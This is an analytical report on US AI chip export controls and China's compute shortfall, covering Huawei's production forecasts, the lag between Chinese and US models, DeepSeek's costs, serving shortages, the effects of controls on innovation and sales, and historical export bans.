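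Other Chinese designers are also growing. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its Zhenwu 810E chips, which it compares to Nvidia's H20. Cambricon aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026, and its revenue doubled in the first half. But Tom's Hardware notes that Cambricon needs the same SMIC wafers as Huawei, and it also needs HBM. When memory is the limit, Huawei can't use the stacks that go into Cambricon's chips. More designers give Chinese customers more choice and may produce better chips, but they won't add much to total output until factories make more wafers and memory.

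Rising prices suggest that supply is still short. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% because of a component shortage, according to Inc. Russia. Reuters found increases of 20% to 50% at four Chinese chip designers.

### How earlier forecasts fared

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips would meet 70% of China's demand by 2025 | About 30% |
| Chinese tools would have 30% of the home market by 2025 | About 35% |
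| The toolmaker SMEE would have a 28-nanometre lithography machine within months, repeated for about ten years | Nothing better than a 90-nanometre machine in regular production |
| Huawei would test EUV production in 2025 and start mass production in 2026 | No confirmation |
| Huawei would make 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025 | About 800,000, by Epoch's estimate |
| The Ascend 960 would arrive in late 2027 | Now due in the first quarter of 2027 |

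The predictions about SMEE come from an industry expert who spoke anonymously to The Insider for *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США*. The figure of 805,000 chips comes from SemiAnalysis. The Decoder reported it in September 2025, when most of the year had already passed. Epoch's estimate is a weak check on that figure because it uses some of SemiAnalysis's data.

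Forecasts of new lithography machines have been much too optimistic, but analysts have done better at predicting what China can make with the machines it already has. Huawei has also moved up the planned launch of the Ascend 960, but the chip is not out yet, and a launch date does not indicate how many Huawei will make. The forecasting record gives some support to Epoch's estimates through 2028, which mostly assume more production with known methods and no new lithography.

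### What would have to change

Because the gap in 2028 is a product, no single surprise would close it. If CXMT and its Chinese rivals gave Huawei as much memory as Nvidia gets, Nvidia would still produce nine times the compute. If Huawei's chips matched Nvidia's for each gigabyte, the shortage of memory would still leave it 11 times behind. To catch up before 2030, Huawei would need several of Epoch's assumptions to fail together:

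- CXMT's yields and factories improve no faster than analysts expect, and the 950PR really does use cheaper memory.
- SMIC has no usable EUV machine before 2030, and Huawei doesn't fold its AI chips earlier.
- Nvidia keeps to its plans and TSMC keeps supplying it. Rubin Ultra's largest systems have already slipped to 2028, and a serious interruption in Taiwan would do more for Huawei's relative position than anything on its own roadmap.
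- Peak arithmetic is a fair measure. By memory bandwidth the gap in 2028 is 32 times instead of 100, and better software or methods that need less memory could make Chinese chips more useful, though Nvidia's customers could use many of the same methods.

Huawei could weaken the January 2026 rule, which allows some chips to be sold to China under case-by-case review, without catching up with Nvidia. The Ascend 960DT should have a TPP of about 16,000, roughly the same as the H200's, and a memory bandwidth of 9,600 gigabytes per second, well above the rule's limit of 6,500. If Huawei keeps to its schedule, the 970 will pass the rule's TPP limit of 21,000 in late 2028. From then on, Chinese companies would want the chips the rule covers only because Huawei couldn't make enough of its own.

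## From a shortage of chips to weaker models

Chinese companies have access to about a seventh of the world's AI compute, yet their best models in 2026 were usually only four to seven months behind the American ones. Compute spending at individual companies differs by much more than a factor of seven. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Among Chinese developers, MiniMax disclosed spending $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, each over a one-year period ending in 2025.

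### What a tenfold gap should cost

The compute that developers use to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the leader's compute grows by a factor *G* each year and is *R* times the follower's, then:

years behind in compute = log *R* / log *G*

If compute grows fivefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is 17 months behind. Epoch AI's 90% range for that growth is fourfold to sixfold, which gives a lag of 20 to 15 months.

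Seventeen months ago, the leader trained with as much compute as the follower has now. The follower's models can be less than 17 months behind, because it can use methods that the leader didn't have then. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022, so methods became about 2.5 times as efficient each year. If methods for language models improve at a similar rate and both sides know the same methods, compute and methods together advance 12.6-fold a year, and the lag shrinks to 11 months.

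| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Months behind in compute | Months behind in capability, with shared methods |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 8 | 5 |
| 5× | 12 | 8 |
| 10× | 17 | 11 |
| 20× | 22 | 14 |

By the same calculation, a lag of four to seven months corresponds to a compute gap of only 2.3 to 4.4 times. If the real gap is tenfold, Chinese developers are making up a factor of roughly two to four in other ways. The estimate is rough because its rate of improvement comes from image recognition.

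Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly gave investors figures that fit the table. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) cites minutes of a meeting, according to which the company was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American firms and had about a twentieth of their compute. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. But *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after comments attributed to Liang went viral.

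The lag depends on the logarithm of the compute gap, so even a large loss of compute adds only a few months. If Chinese companies lost all the compute they rent abroad, which is more than a third of their total, they would fall about two months further behind. If they had only Chinese-made chips, which provide about a third of their present compute, they would fall about five months further behind. Both figures assume that training compute shrinks in proportion to the total, and developers could reduce the delay by cutting other uses first.

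The lag could also grow without any new restrictions. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months. Longer runs have multiplied training compute by about 1.4 a year, so once they stop lengthening, compute might grow only 3.6-fold a year. A tenfold gap would then equal 22 months of compute growth instead of 17.

### How followers make up the difference

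A follower can put a larger share of its compute than the leader does into the models it releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax's share was 22.6%. If a follower with a tenth of OpenAI's budget spent it as MiniMax does, its final runs would be about a quarter as large as OpenAI's. But Z.ai's share was 12.3%, and MiniMax's share falls to about the same level excluding its video models, so there is little evidence that followers do this.

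A country has more room than a single company to concentrate its chips on one training run. Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs it has estimated, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. About 234,000 H100s running at a quarter of their peak speed could do that in 100 days. That many chips would be 8% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China.

But the chips belong to many companies, and a single training run needs its chips linked together. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had only about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series GPUs in July, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. In an unconfirmed transcript of the same meeting, translated by Momentum Works, Liang complained that far too many Chinese firms build foundation models, while the United States has "maybe three". American firms can also concentrate compute further. Epoch AI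 notes that the top laboratories use a minority of the world's compute, so for now their share can grow faster than the world's total.

Scarcity also pushes developers towards methods that need fewer computing resources. Kyle Chan of Brookings described several to Congress in April 2026, in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*. Chinese laboratories rely heavily on models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and Z.ai adopted its method. Alibaba and Moonshot store parameters in 4 bits.

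Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that such ingenuity probably doesn't favour followers overall. A developer with little compute may take more risks, because it loses less when a run fails. But new methods need testing at scale, which the leaders are better able to do. The leaders also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. And they can read what DeepSeek publishes.

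Copying helps the follower more. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Distillation, training on a stronger model's answers, probably saves the most compute. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train its own.

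The remaining explanation is that Chinese developers still use foreign chips. Epoch AI says that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek rely mainly on Nvidia. From Chinese job advertisements, it judged that laboratories often run models on domestic chips but rarely use those chips for the main training of large models. Liang seems frank about this in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, where he tells investors that bigger internet companies need Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek does, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". The small gap in models therefore comes partly from leaks in the controls.

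### Why both the follower and the leader advance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how a capability can spread while the best-funded developer stays in front. Their central quantity is compute efficiency, which is how much model performance a given amount of money buys:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

The function *f*ₕ turns dollars into operations, and improves as chips perform more operations per dollar. The function *f*ₐ turns operations into performance, and improves as training methods get better. An improvement in either has an "access effect", which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance so that more developers can afford it, and a "performance effect", which raises the performance that every developer, including the richest, gets for its money.

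For example, suppose three developers spend $1 billion, $100 million and $10 million on training, and some new capability needs what $1 billion buys today. The price performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years. Combined with the image-recognition rate for methods, that makes each dollar go about 3.6 times as far every year:

| Value of each budget, in millions of today's dollars | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years |
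|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer ($1 billion) | 1,000 | 12,700 | 161,000 |
| Medium developer ($100 million) | 100 | 1,270 | 16,100 |
| Small developer ($10 million) | 10 | 127 | 1,610 |

The medium developer passes the 1,000 mark within two years and the small one within four. By then the large developer is far beyond it and still has ten times as much effective compute as the medium one. An export control that halved the medium developer's compute would delay it by about six and a half months in reaching the mark and every later capability, but would not permanently prevent it from reaching any of them.

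The budgets in this example stay constant. In practice, the largest developers have raised theirs fastest, which widens the gap. They have also become more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

A lead in AI shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra compute now barely improves them and followers can catch up. Chip controls will therefore lose their effect first on tasks that models already do nearly perfectly. Their effect should last longest where each improvement still matters, particularly where rivals compete directly. In trading, for example, a firm with even a slightly better model can take most of the gains.

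### What DeepSeek's cheap models showed

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that overcame the controls. Fortune (2025) reported that its founder, Liang, who also ran a hedge fund, began buying thousands of Nvidia GPUs in 2021, before the United States restricted them. In its technical report on V3, released in December 2024, DeepSeek reported training the model on 2,048 H800s for a total of about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, it put the additional cost of turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 at $294,000.

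The $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, the total cost was about $25 million to $58 million, still far less than OpenAI's $5 billion.

Opponents of the controls concluded that clever design could substitute for hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limited Chinese compute, but attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data. It calls the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint outdated.

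Supporters of the controls can reasonably reply that DeepSeek trained on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the loose 2022 rule. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 names the same chip, according to HK01's *黃仁勳辭職風波加劇不確定性* (2026). So these models cannot show what Chinese developers would have achieved under the stricter 2023 rule.

R1 was also a follower, since OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. This supports the idea that a follower can manage with a tenth of the leader's compute, but not that the follower could have led with that much.

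Reasoning models also need more compute when people use them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* points out that OpenAI's engineers had shown that o1 did better when it had more time to think. DeepSeek restricted access after R1's release because it lacked capacity, according to Exame's *DeepSeek limita acesso a API após alta demanda por seu chatbot*.

### Serving users takes more chips than training

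Because every answer takes compute, the number of exchanges a developer can serve depends on their length:

exchanges served per day = daily compute available / (tokens per exchange × compute per token)

The number of tokens used per exchange has been rising quickly. Li Boxun, a Chinese computing executive, says in The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* that an exchange with a chatbot used to involve a few hundred Chinese characters. Reasoning models raised that to about 10,000 tokens, and in 2026 the average passed 50,000 as people began using AI agents. If each token takes the same amount of computing, the fivefold increase means the same chips can handle only a fifth as many exchanges. Better software offsets some of the loss.

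In the first quarter of 2026, demand for AI compute in China was 417% higher than a year earlier, while supply was only 128% higher, according to a state-backed research academy cited in Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China’s AI Chip Boom* (2026). If supply had matched demand a year earlier, it would have covered about 44% of demand in the first quarter of 2026.

Developers responded to the shortage by rationing access. Moonshot paused new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3 in July. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company wrote, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). In November DeepSeek's app stopped supporting long conversations that had been inactive for more than a week, and cut the longest text a user could enter to about 40,000 characters. DeepSeek told users it was doing this because it lacked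 computing power, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek因算力不足限縮使用 長對話、每日額度雙雙受限*. The service had already had eight outages since the start of October.

A shortage of chips can also hold back research. Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to its next generation of models, while meeting customers' demand took most of his own team's resources. Liang went further in the minutes, attributing all the differences between Chinese and American AI, including talent, to compute. Both men lead teams that would benefit from more chips, and Liang was raising money to buy them. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after a visit to a Shanghai AI conference, is less alarming. It describes scarcity as "a managed condition rather than a crisis" whose burdens include the engineering time spent adapting models to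 Chinese chips.

Chinese use of AI models has kept growing despite rationing. It reached about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times the level of six months earlier, while prices roughly doubled, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom*. Chinese models still cost about a ninth as much as comparable foreign ones.

American companies have shortages too. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was limiting use at peak hours and OpenAI dropped its video app Sora partly to free compute, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. An outage at DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence that export controls are working. Chinese and American companies differ in the scale of their shortages, and money explains part of the difference. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion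 in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Liang told investors that even if DeepSeek spent all of the $7.4 billion it had just raised on compute, it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones. Lifting the controls would not have solved that problem.

Open weights let Chinese developers reach more users than their own chips could serve. A company in Japan or California can download Kimi K3 and run it on Nvidia chips that Moonshot never had to buy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that this helps Chinese firms stay close to the frontier despite limited compute, because wide use leads to improvements, which bring more use. But the developer gives up much of the revenue. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in The Korea Times, argues that denying Chinese firms the best chips "degrades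 their ability to directly serve AI to global publics".

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones during 2025, and that the lasting American advantage would be total compute. The first forecast was too early, but the second has held up better. A country can run six times as many AI agents as another with equally good models, and that difference matters as much to an economy or an army as a few points on a benchmark.

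### What a few months are worth

Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reprints a January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman. They ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence, which would far outpace humans and could improve itself, or level off for a long time. They also ask whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy. If AI accelerates and breakthroughs are hard to copy, they want the tightest controls officials can enforce on every part of the chip supply chain.

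Their two questions should be considered together, because faster progress alone does not widen a lead. Suppose a follower is six months behind and AI research then speeds up fivefold. If the follower learns every new method immediately and lacks only compute, the capability gap stays the same size and the lead shrinks to about five weeks. If the follower instead needs six months to work out each secret method, it stays six months behind and the capability gap becomes five times as large. On Epoch's index, a gap of seven points would grow to 35, roughly the distance between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.

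Automated research could also lengthen the lag. Automated researchers are copies of a model running on chips, and testing their ideas takes more chips. A country with more compute could therefore run more of them and find new methods sooner. Epoch AI calls this a "wildcard" that could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed fixed. David Feith similarly argues, in a piece published by the Hudson Institute, that scale in training, experiments and deployment is a growing advantage in frontier AI.

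Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) makes the opposite case. It accepts that a strict blockade might make sense if superintelligence were close and needed chips that only the United States had. But it argues that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", that language models have become commodities that differ mainly in price and ease of use, and that Chinese firms can build good ones anyway. Delaying those firms by a few months would then give the United States no decisive advantage, while American suppliers would lose the top end of the world's largest chip market. The paper therefore concludes that Washington was right to allow sales of the H200.

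The evidence since that article appeared in February 2026 is against the first of these claims. In November, Epoch AI still found the best score on its index rising by 14 points a year, compared with six points for models that do not reason at length. Brookings also cites Z.ai's GLM-5 as having relied entirely on Chinese chips, which would make it an exception to Epoch AI's finding about how laboratories train.

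AI also seems to be speeding up AI research. Globaia summarises an October 2026 estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It also judged that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

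Liang also appears to believe that AI will speed up its own development. In the transcript, he says the main purpose of DeepSeek's next model is to help the company build the one after it, and that progress may become "non-linear" as a result.

Brookings makes a stronger point about copying. If American firms already had a compounding advantage, the number of months by which Chinese models trail should be growing, and most estimates for 2026 do not clearly show that. However, Tang Jie of Z.ai has said the gap may be widening. Also, a compute advantage that compounds only once AI does most of the research would not be visible yet.

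Chan, who takes a position between the two, told Congress that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up China's chip industry over the medium and long term. That tradeoff is attractive if the next two or three years are decisive, but much less so if AI matters most in the 2030s.

Which control is most useful also depends on when AI takes over most AI research. A ban on chip sales takes a year or two to hurt a country that already owns many chips, so a ban imposed in 2027 would do little if AI took over most AI research that same year. The rule on rented computing could have an effect within months. Controls on chipmaking tools work even more slowly than a ban on chip sales, and are most useful if the competition lasts into the next decade.

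## What controls do to sales and innovation on both sides

Some critics think that chip controls shorten the American lead instead of protecting it. *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro 2026) argues that Chinese firms buy from Huawei because they fear losing American supplies, and that these sales fund research that improves Huawei's chips, while American companies lose sales that would have paid for their own research. Castro heads ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by corporations. CSIS adds that Chinese products need only be "nearly as good" to win the revenue that funds the next round of investment.

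### Who gains the Chinese market

There is good evidence that Chinese suppliers pick up the business American firms lose. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happened after BIS added Chinese companies to its lists of restricted buyers. The companies lost American suppliers but found so many new Chinese ones that their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Sellers in third countries also gained. For example, Chinese firms bought ASML machines for years before the Dutch government restricted them.

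American suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted. They ended 50% to 75% more of these relationships than similar companies did, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones in China. They may have feared that an unrestricted customer would pass the goods on. Chinese suppliers therefore gained a larger market than the rules created.

Castro writes that Chinese companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology for AI chips five years ago. According to CSIS, TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would have 50% of their home market in 2026. CSIS also counts at least nine Chinese companies that have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips. Nvidia now expects no revenue from selling data-centre compute to China, so Chinese suppliers' share of legal sales there is probably well above 50%.

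Chinese chip designers' share of their home market is a poor measure of the industry's strength, because it also rises when imports fall. Chinese designers should produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If Chinese customers bought the 4.2 million they need to keep their share of world compute, domestic chips would make up 26% of the market. If restrictions held total purchases to 2.2 million, the same output would make up 50%.

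### Beijing's part in closing the market

Beijing, like Washington, is limiting Nvidia's sales in China. CSIS reports that Beijing has encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning a cap on the number of advanced AI chips they could import. In 2024 China's industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

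The H200 was a test of whether American rules alone protected Huawei's market. Very few of the chips Washington approved reached China, even though buyers were still paying smugglers well above the normal price. Lifting the American controls would therefore not be enough to restore Nvidia's Chinese sales. Castro accepts that Chinese agencies and industry associations have opposed a return to American suppliers, but he attributes their opposition to the controls.

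China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips began before the controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and a year later its *Made in China 2025* plan made self-sufficiency in chips a goal. CSIS puts public funding since then at about $150 billion, nearly three times the $52.7 billion that the American CHIPS Act authorised in 2022. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, concludes that they therefore cannot have started the programme. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that the $47.5 billion chip fund China announced in May 2024, which looks like a response to the controls, was the third round of state investment in a decade.

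Chinese chipmakers lacked customers as well as money. CSIS says the government had pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were better. Chinese toolmakers also won few customers at home before the controls, despite years of state support, but their market share has more than doubled since. The threat of losing foreign supplies gave customers their own reason to try Chinese products.

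How much of the shift the controls caused is still uncertain. Chinese products were improving anyway, and CSIS acknowledges that no comprehensive data exists on the pace of replacement. The United States had also restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, which makes the effect of the October 2022 controls harder to isolate. Most plausibly, the plans and funding for replacement came first, and American restrictions made customers much more willing to go along with them.

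### Research and patents in restricted firms

A larger home market speeds up China's progress only if companies use it to improve. The best evidence comes from a 2007 American rule in which BIS tightened controls on goods that could help China's military. After public comments, BIS dropped 18 of the 77 product categories in its draft. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only products in the 18 dropped categories.

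The affected firms' imports of restricted goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% worldwide, so other countries did not make up the loss. In the six years after the rule, these firms increased research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3% relative to the comparison group. Private companies drove the increase. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4%.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed 361% more patent applications related to those goods, an increase from about two a year per 100 suppliers to about nine. These suppliers probably resemble Huawei more closely than the importers do, since they stood to win the business that foreign sellers lost.

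The two groups in this comparison may have differed from the start, because BIS considered military use and foreign availability when it chose which products to drop. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a similar one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not. They also found a rise in patents that the Chinese authorities had actually granted, which makes it less likely that firms were simply filing copies of foreign inventions.

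Studies of the Entity List, which restricts named companies, are less encouraging for Chinese firms. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), matched firms that BIS blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 with others that had similar patent records. Blacklisting reduced patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for how often other inventors cited the patents. All of the decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Firms without such partners filed more patents than before, and firms with the largest patent stocks were hurt less.

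In *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, Yu, Wang and Zhang found that American export controls reduced innovation at publicly listed Chinese companies in the short term. They studied the years 2010 to 2017 and attributed part of the effect to lower-quality imported inputs.

Research spending is harder to interpret because some studies measure it as a ratio. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* found that the research intensity of blacklisted manufacturers rose by 16.58% the following year. Intensity is research spending divided by a measure of the firm's size, usually its sales or assets. If a firm's assets shrink by 14% and its research budget stays the same, its intensity rises by about 16%, even though it spends no more on research.

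*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) finds, using data from 2015 to 2022, that blacklisted firms' assets fell while their research spending did not change significantly. Firms facing a presumption of denial received more government subsidies, but the extra money did not produce a measurable increase in research.

Huawei, the company people most often cite as proof that blacklisting backfires, kept raising its research spending after BIS blacklisted it in 2019, but more slowly than before. By Hayakawa and Yang's figures, it spent 59.6 billion yuan in 2015, 101.5 billion in 2018 and 161.5 billion in 2022. That is growth of about 19% a year in the three years to 2018 and 12% a year in the four years after, which is still impressive for a company whose sales suffered badly. Huawei may nonetheless have moved a larger share of the budget into chips.

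*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 blacklisted firms with similar ones and found that revenue fell by 58% and employment by 33% over the five years after listing. Solvency did not change significantly. The sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it probably misses some that failed. The researchers work for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government.

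A blacklisted company's lost sales may go to another Chinese company, so none of these results shows the effect on China as a whole. The controls on AI chips apply to all Chinese buyers, which makes them more like the 2007 rule than the Entity List. But AI chips are much harder to replace than most of the goods covered by that rule, and a company that applies for a patent may still be far from having a working chip factory.

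Krugman's model gives a sense of how large a response would have to be. In the earlier example, a control that halved the follower's rate of imitation raised the leader's share of exclusive goods from 50% to 67%. Suppose the follower then increases its research by 49%, as the firms in the 2007 study did, and imitation rises in proportion:

| | Leader's innovation per year | Follower's imitation per year | Leader's exclusive share |
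|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Control, no response | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Control, follower does 49% more research | 20% | 14.9% | 57% |
| The same, and leader innovates a quarter less | 15% | 14.9% | 50% |

The follower's response cancels more than half of the gain from the control. The control would achieve nothing only if the follower doubled its rate of imitation again or the leader's own innovation fell by about a quarter. This estimate assumes that imitation rises in proportion to research, which is generous to the follower because it ignores the tools and memory that Chinese firms cannot buy.

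### What American firms have lost

American suppliers lose money when BIS restricts their customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5% more than expected in the 20 days after an announcement, a loss of about $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion for all 156 in the sample. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6% compared with similar exporters. They did not find enough new customers to make up for the lost sales, and banks lent them less.

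The exporters' capital spending did not fall significantly, and the study did not measure research. It covers restrictions across all industries up to 2022, most of them from before the AI chip controls. It is strong evidence that restrictions reduce exporters' sales, but it doesn't establish that exporters then innovate less.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* used earnings calls to identify which of the 30 companies in the main American chip-stock index the October 2022 rules had affected. The affected companies spent 68% more on research in the two years after the rules than in the two years before, compared with a 27% increase for the others. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, research spending rose by about 30% in both groups.

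The study supports only the conclusion that the controls did not cut the affected firms' research spending below its earlier level. It does not show that the controls helped, because these firms were the ones selling chips and equipment for AI, and CSIS lists the AI boom first among its possible explanations. The study may also leave out some companies that had done badly, because it chose companies that were in the index in September 2024. Nobody knows how much more the firms would have spent with full access to China.

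Nvidia has the most to lose from the controls, but it has grown very fast without China. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter to October 2025. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), revenue was $115.8 billion a year later, and the company expected $130 billion in the following quarter without data-centre compute sales to China.

A shortage of cash does not seem to limit Nvidia's research. In the 2025 quarter, its total operating expenses, which include research, were $5.8 billion, or 10% of revenue, and its operating profit was $36.0 billion. If it had lost another $10 billion of sales at its gross margin of 73%, its operating profit would still have been about $29 billion. In the 2026 quarter, it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders.

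While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia also loses little by not selling to China, because other customers will buy the chips. Jensen Huang said in the 2025 results that "cloud GPUs are sold out". The Chinese market would matter much more if AI spending fell and Nvidia had spare capacity, so the present boom is weak evidence of what the controls would cost over a decade.

In *Decoupling Risks*, also from ITIF, Long (2025) uses a model to estimate that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a complete break with China. That is a rough upper limit on the sales lost to export controls, and it comes to a little over $19 billion a quarter for the whole industry. Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue alone rose by $56 billion between October 2025 and October 2026.

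In Long's model, Chinese firms would gain only $9 billion of the lost sales, while South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European Union firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and Japanese firms $12 billion. The immediate risk to American companies is therefore mostly that firms in allied countries will replace them, and that risk would be smaller if allies adopted the same controls.

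American toolmakers may suffer more lasting damage than Nvidia. CSIS reports that many of them were still selling more to China each year, but that their sales would have grown much faster if Chinese chipmakers had not been moving away from American machines. A chipmaker that has adapted its production to a Chinese machine has little reason to switch back.

Export controls could raise or lower American national income. *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024) models controls that make foreign chip production less efficient. Partly disabling foreign production would lower American real income, while disabling it completely would raise it, by moving production and improving the prices at which the United States trades. In the model, the United States is worst off when controls hurt China's chip industry without stopping it.

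### Selling older chips to keep buyers dependent

Those who want to sell China chips a generation or two old, such as the H200, think such sales can avoid this problem. In their view, Chinese developers would keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia would earn money that otherwise goes to Huawei, and the best chips would stay out of reach. Castro makes the commercial argument that every customer the rules force off American platforms helps finance a competing one.

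The software part of the argument is persuasive. The shortage of Nvidia chips gives Chinese developers a reason to help fix CANN, Huawei's software toolkit, and that reason would weaken if they could buy H200s.

The effect on Huawei's sales would be much weaker at first. While memory shortages limit Huawei's output, imported H200s would mainly go to customers it could not supply. The imports might push Huawei's prices down, but they would also add to China's compute straight away. Huawei would start losing many sales only once its output had grown enough to meet demand.

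FDD replies that China would buy American chips while building its own. Beijing wants technology that is "indigenous and controllable", and FDD expects Chinese companies to use any relaxation of the controls to stockpile chips and learn from them. Even after Washington licensed the H20, Chinese officials and state media warned against relying on American chips. The prediction fits what happened with chipmaking tools, where Chinese factories bought more American machines while working to replace them.

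Dependence is also difficult to use as leverage. It gives Washington power over Chinese companies only if Washington might cut them off, and that possibility makes them look for another supplier. Castro himself argues that companies cannot build billion-dollar businesses on technology that may disappear with the next change of rules. This applies to a licensed H200 as much as to a banned chip. Washington could reassure buyers by promising never to stop sales, but then it would lose the leverage.

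Many of those who make these arguments have money at stake. Nvidia profits from every chip it can sell to China. Anthropic supports tight controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. It also buys Nvidia chips, and when supply is short, sales to China leave fewer for it and other American customers. Castro cites Huawei executives who credit American policy with pushing China towards self-sufficiency, but Huawei gains from a protected home market and from foreigners believing the controls are useless.

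The H200 policy has not settled the argument because Beijing let in too few of the chips to show whether they would have kept developers on CUDA or taken business from Huawei. In a fair test, Chinese companies would be free to buy American chips for several years, and by late 2026 neither government was allowing that.

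## Earlier controls on fast-changing technology

Several earlier controls on fast-changing technology lasted long enough for their outcomes to be known. Britain restricted exports of textile machines, the Western allies restricted exports of computers to the Soviet bloc, and the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers, strong encryption and commercial satellites.

### Textile machines and skilled workers

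Britain made it a crime in 1719 to recruit skilled workers for foreign industry, and in 1774 it banned exports of cotton and linen machinery. Britain had a large lead. Richard Arkwright had patented a water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and the United States had no successful copy until Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 and rebuilt the machine largely from memory. His mill in Rhode Island began spinning at the end of 1790, 16 years after the ban on machinery. By 1814 Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant who had toured British mills, had a power loom working in Massachusetts.

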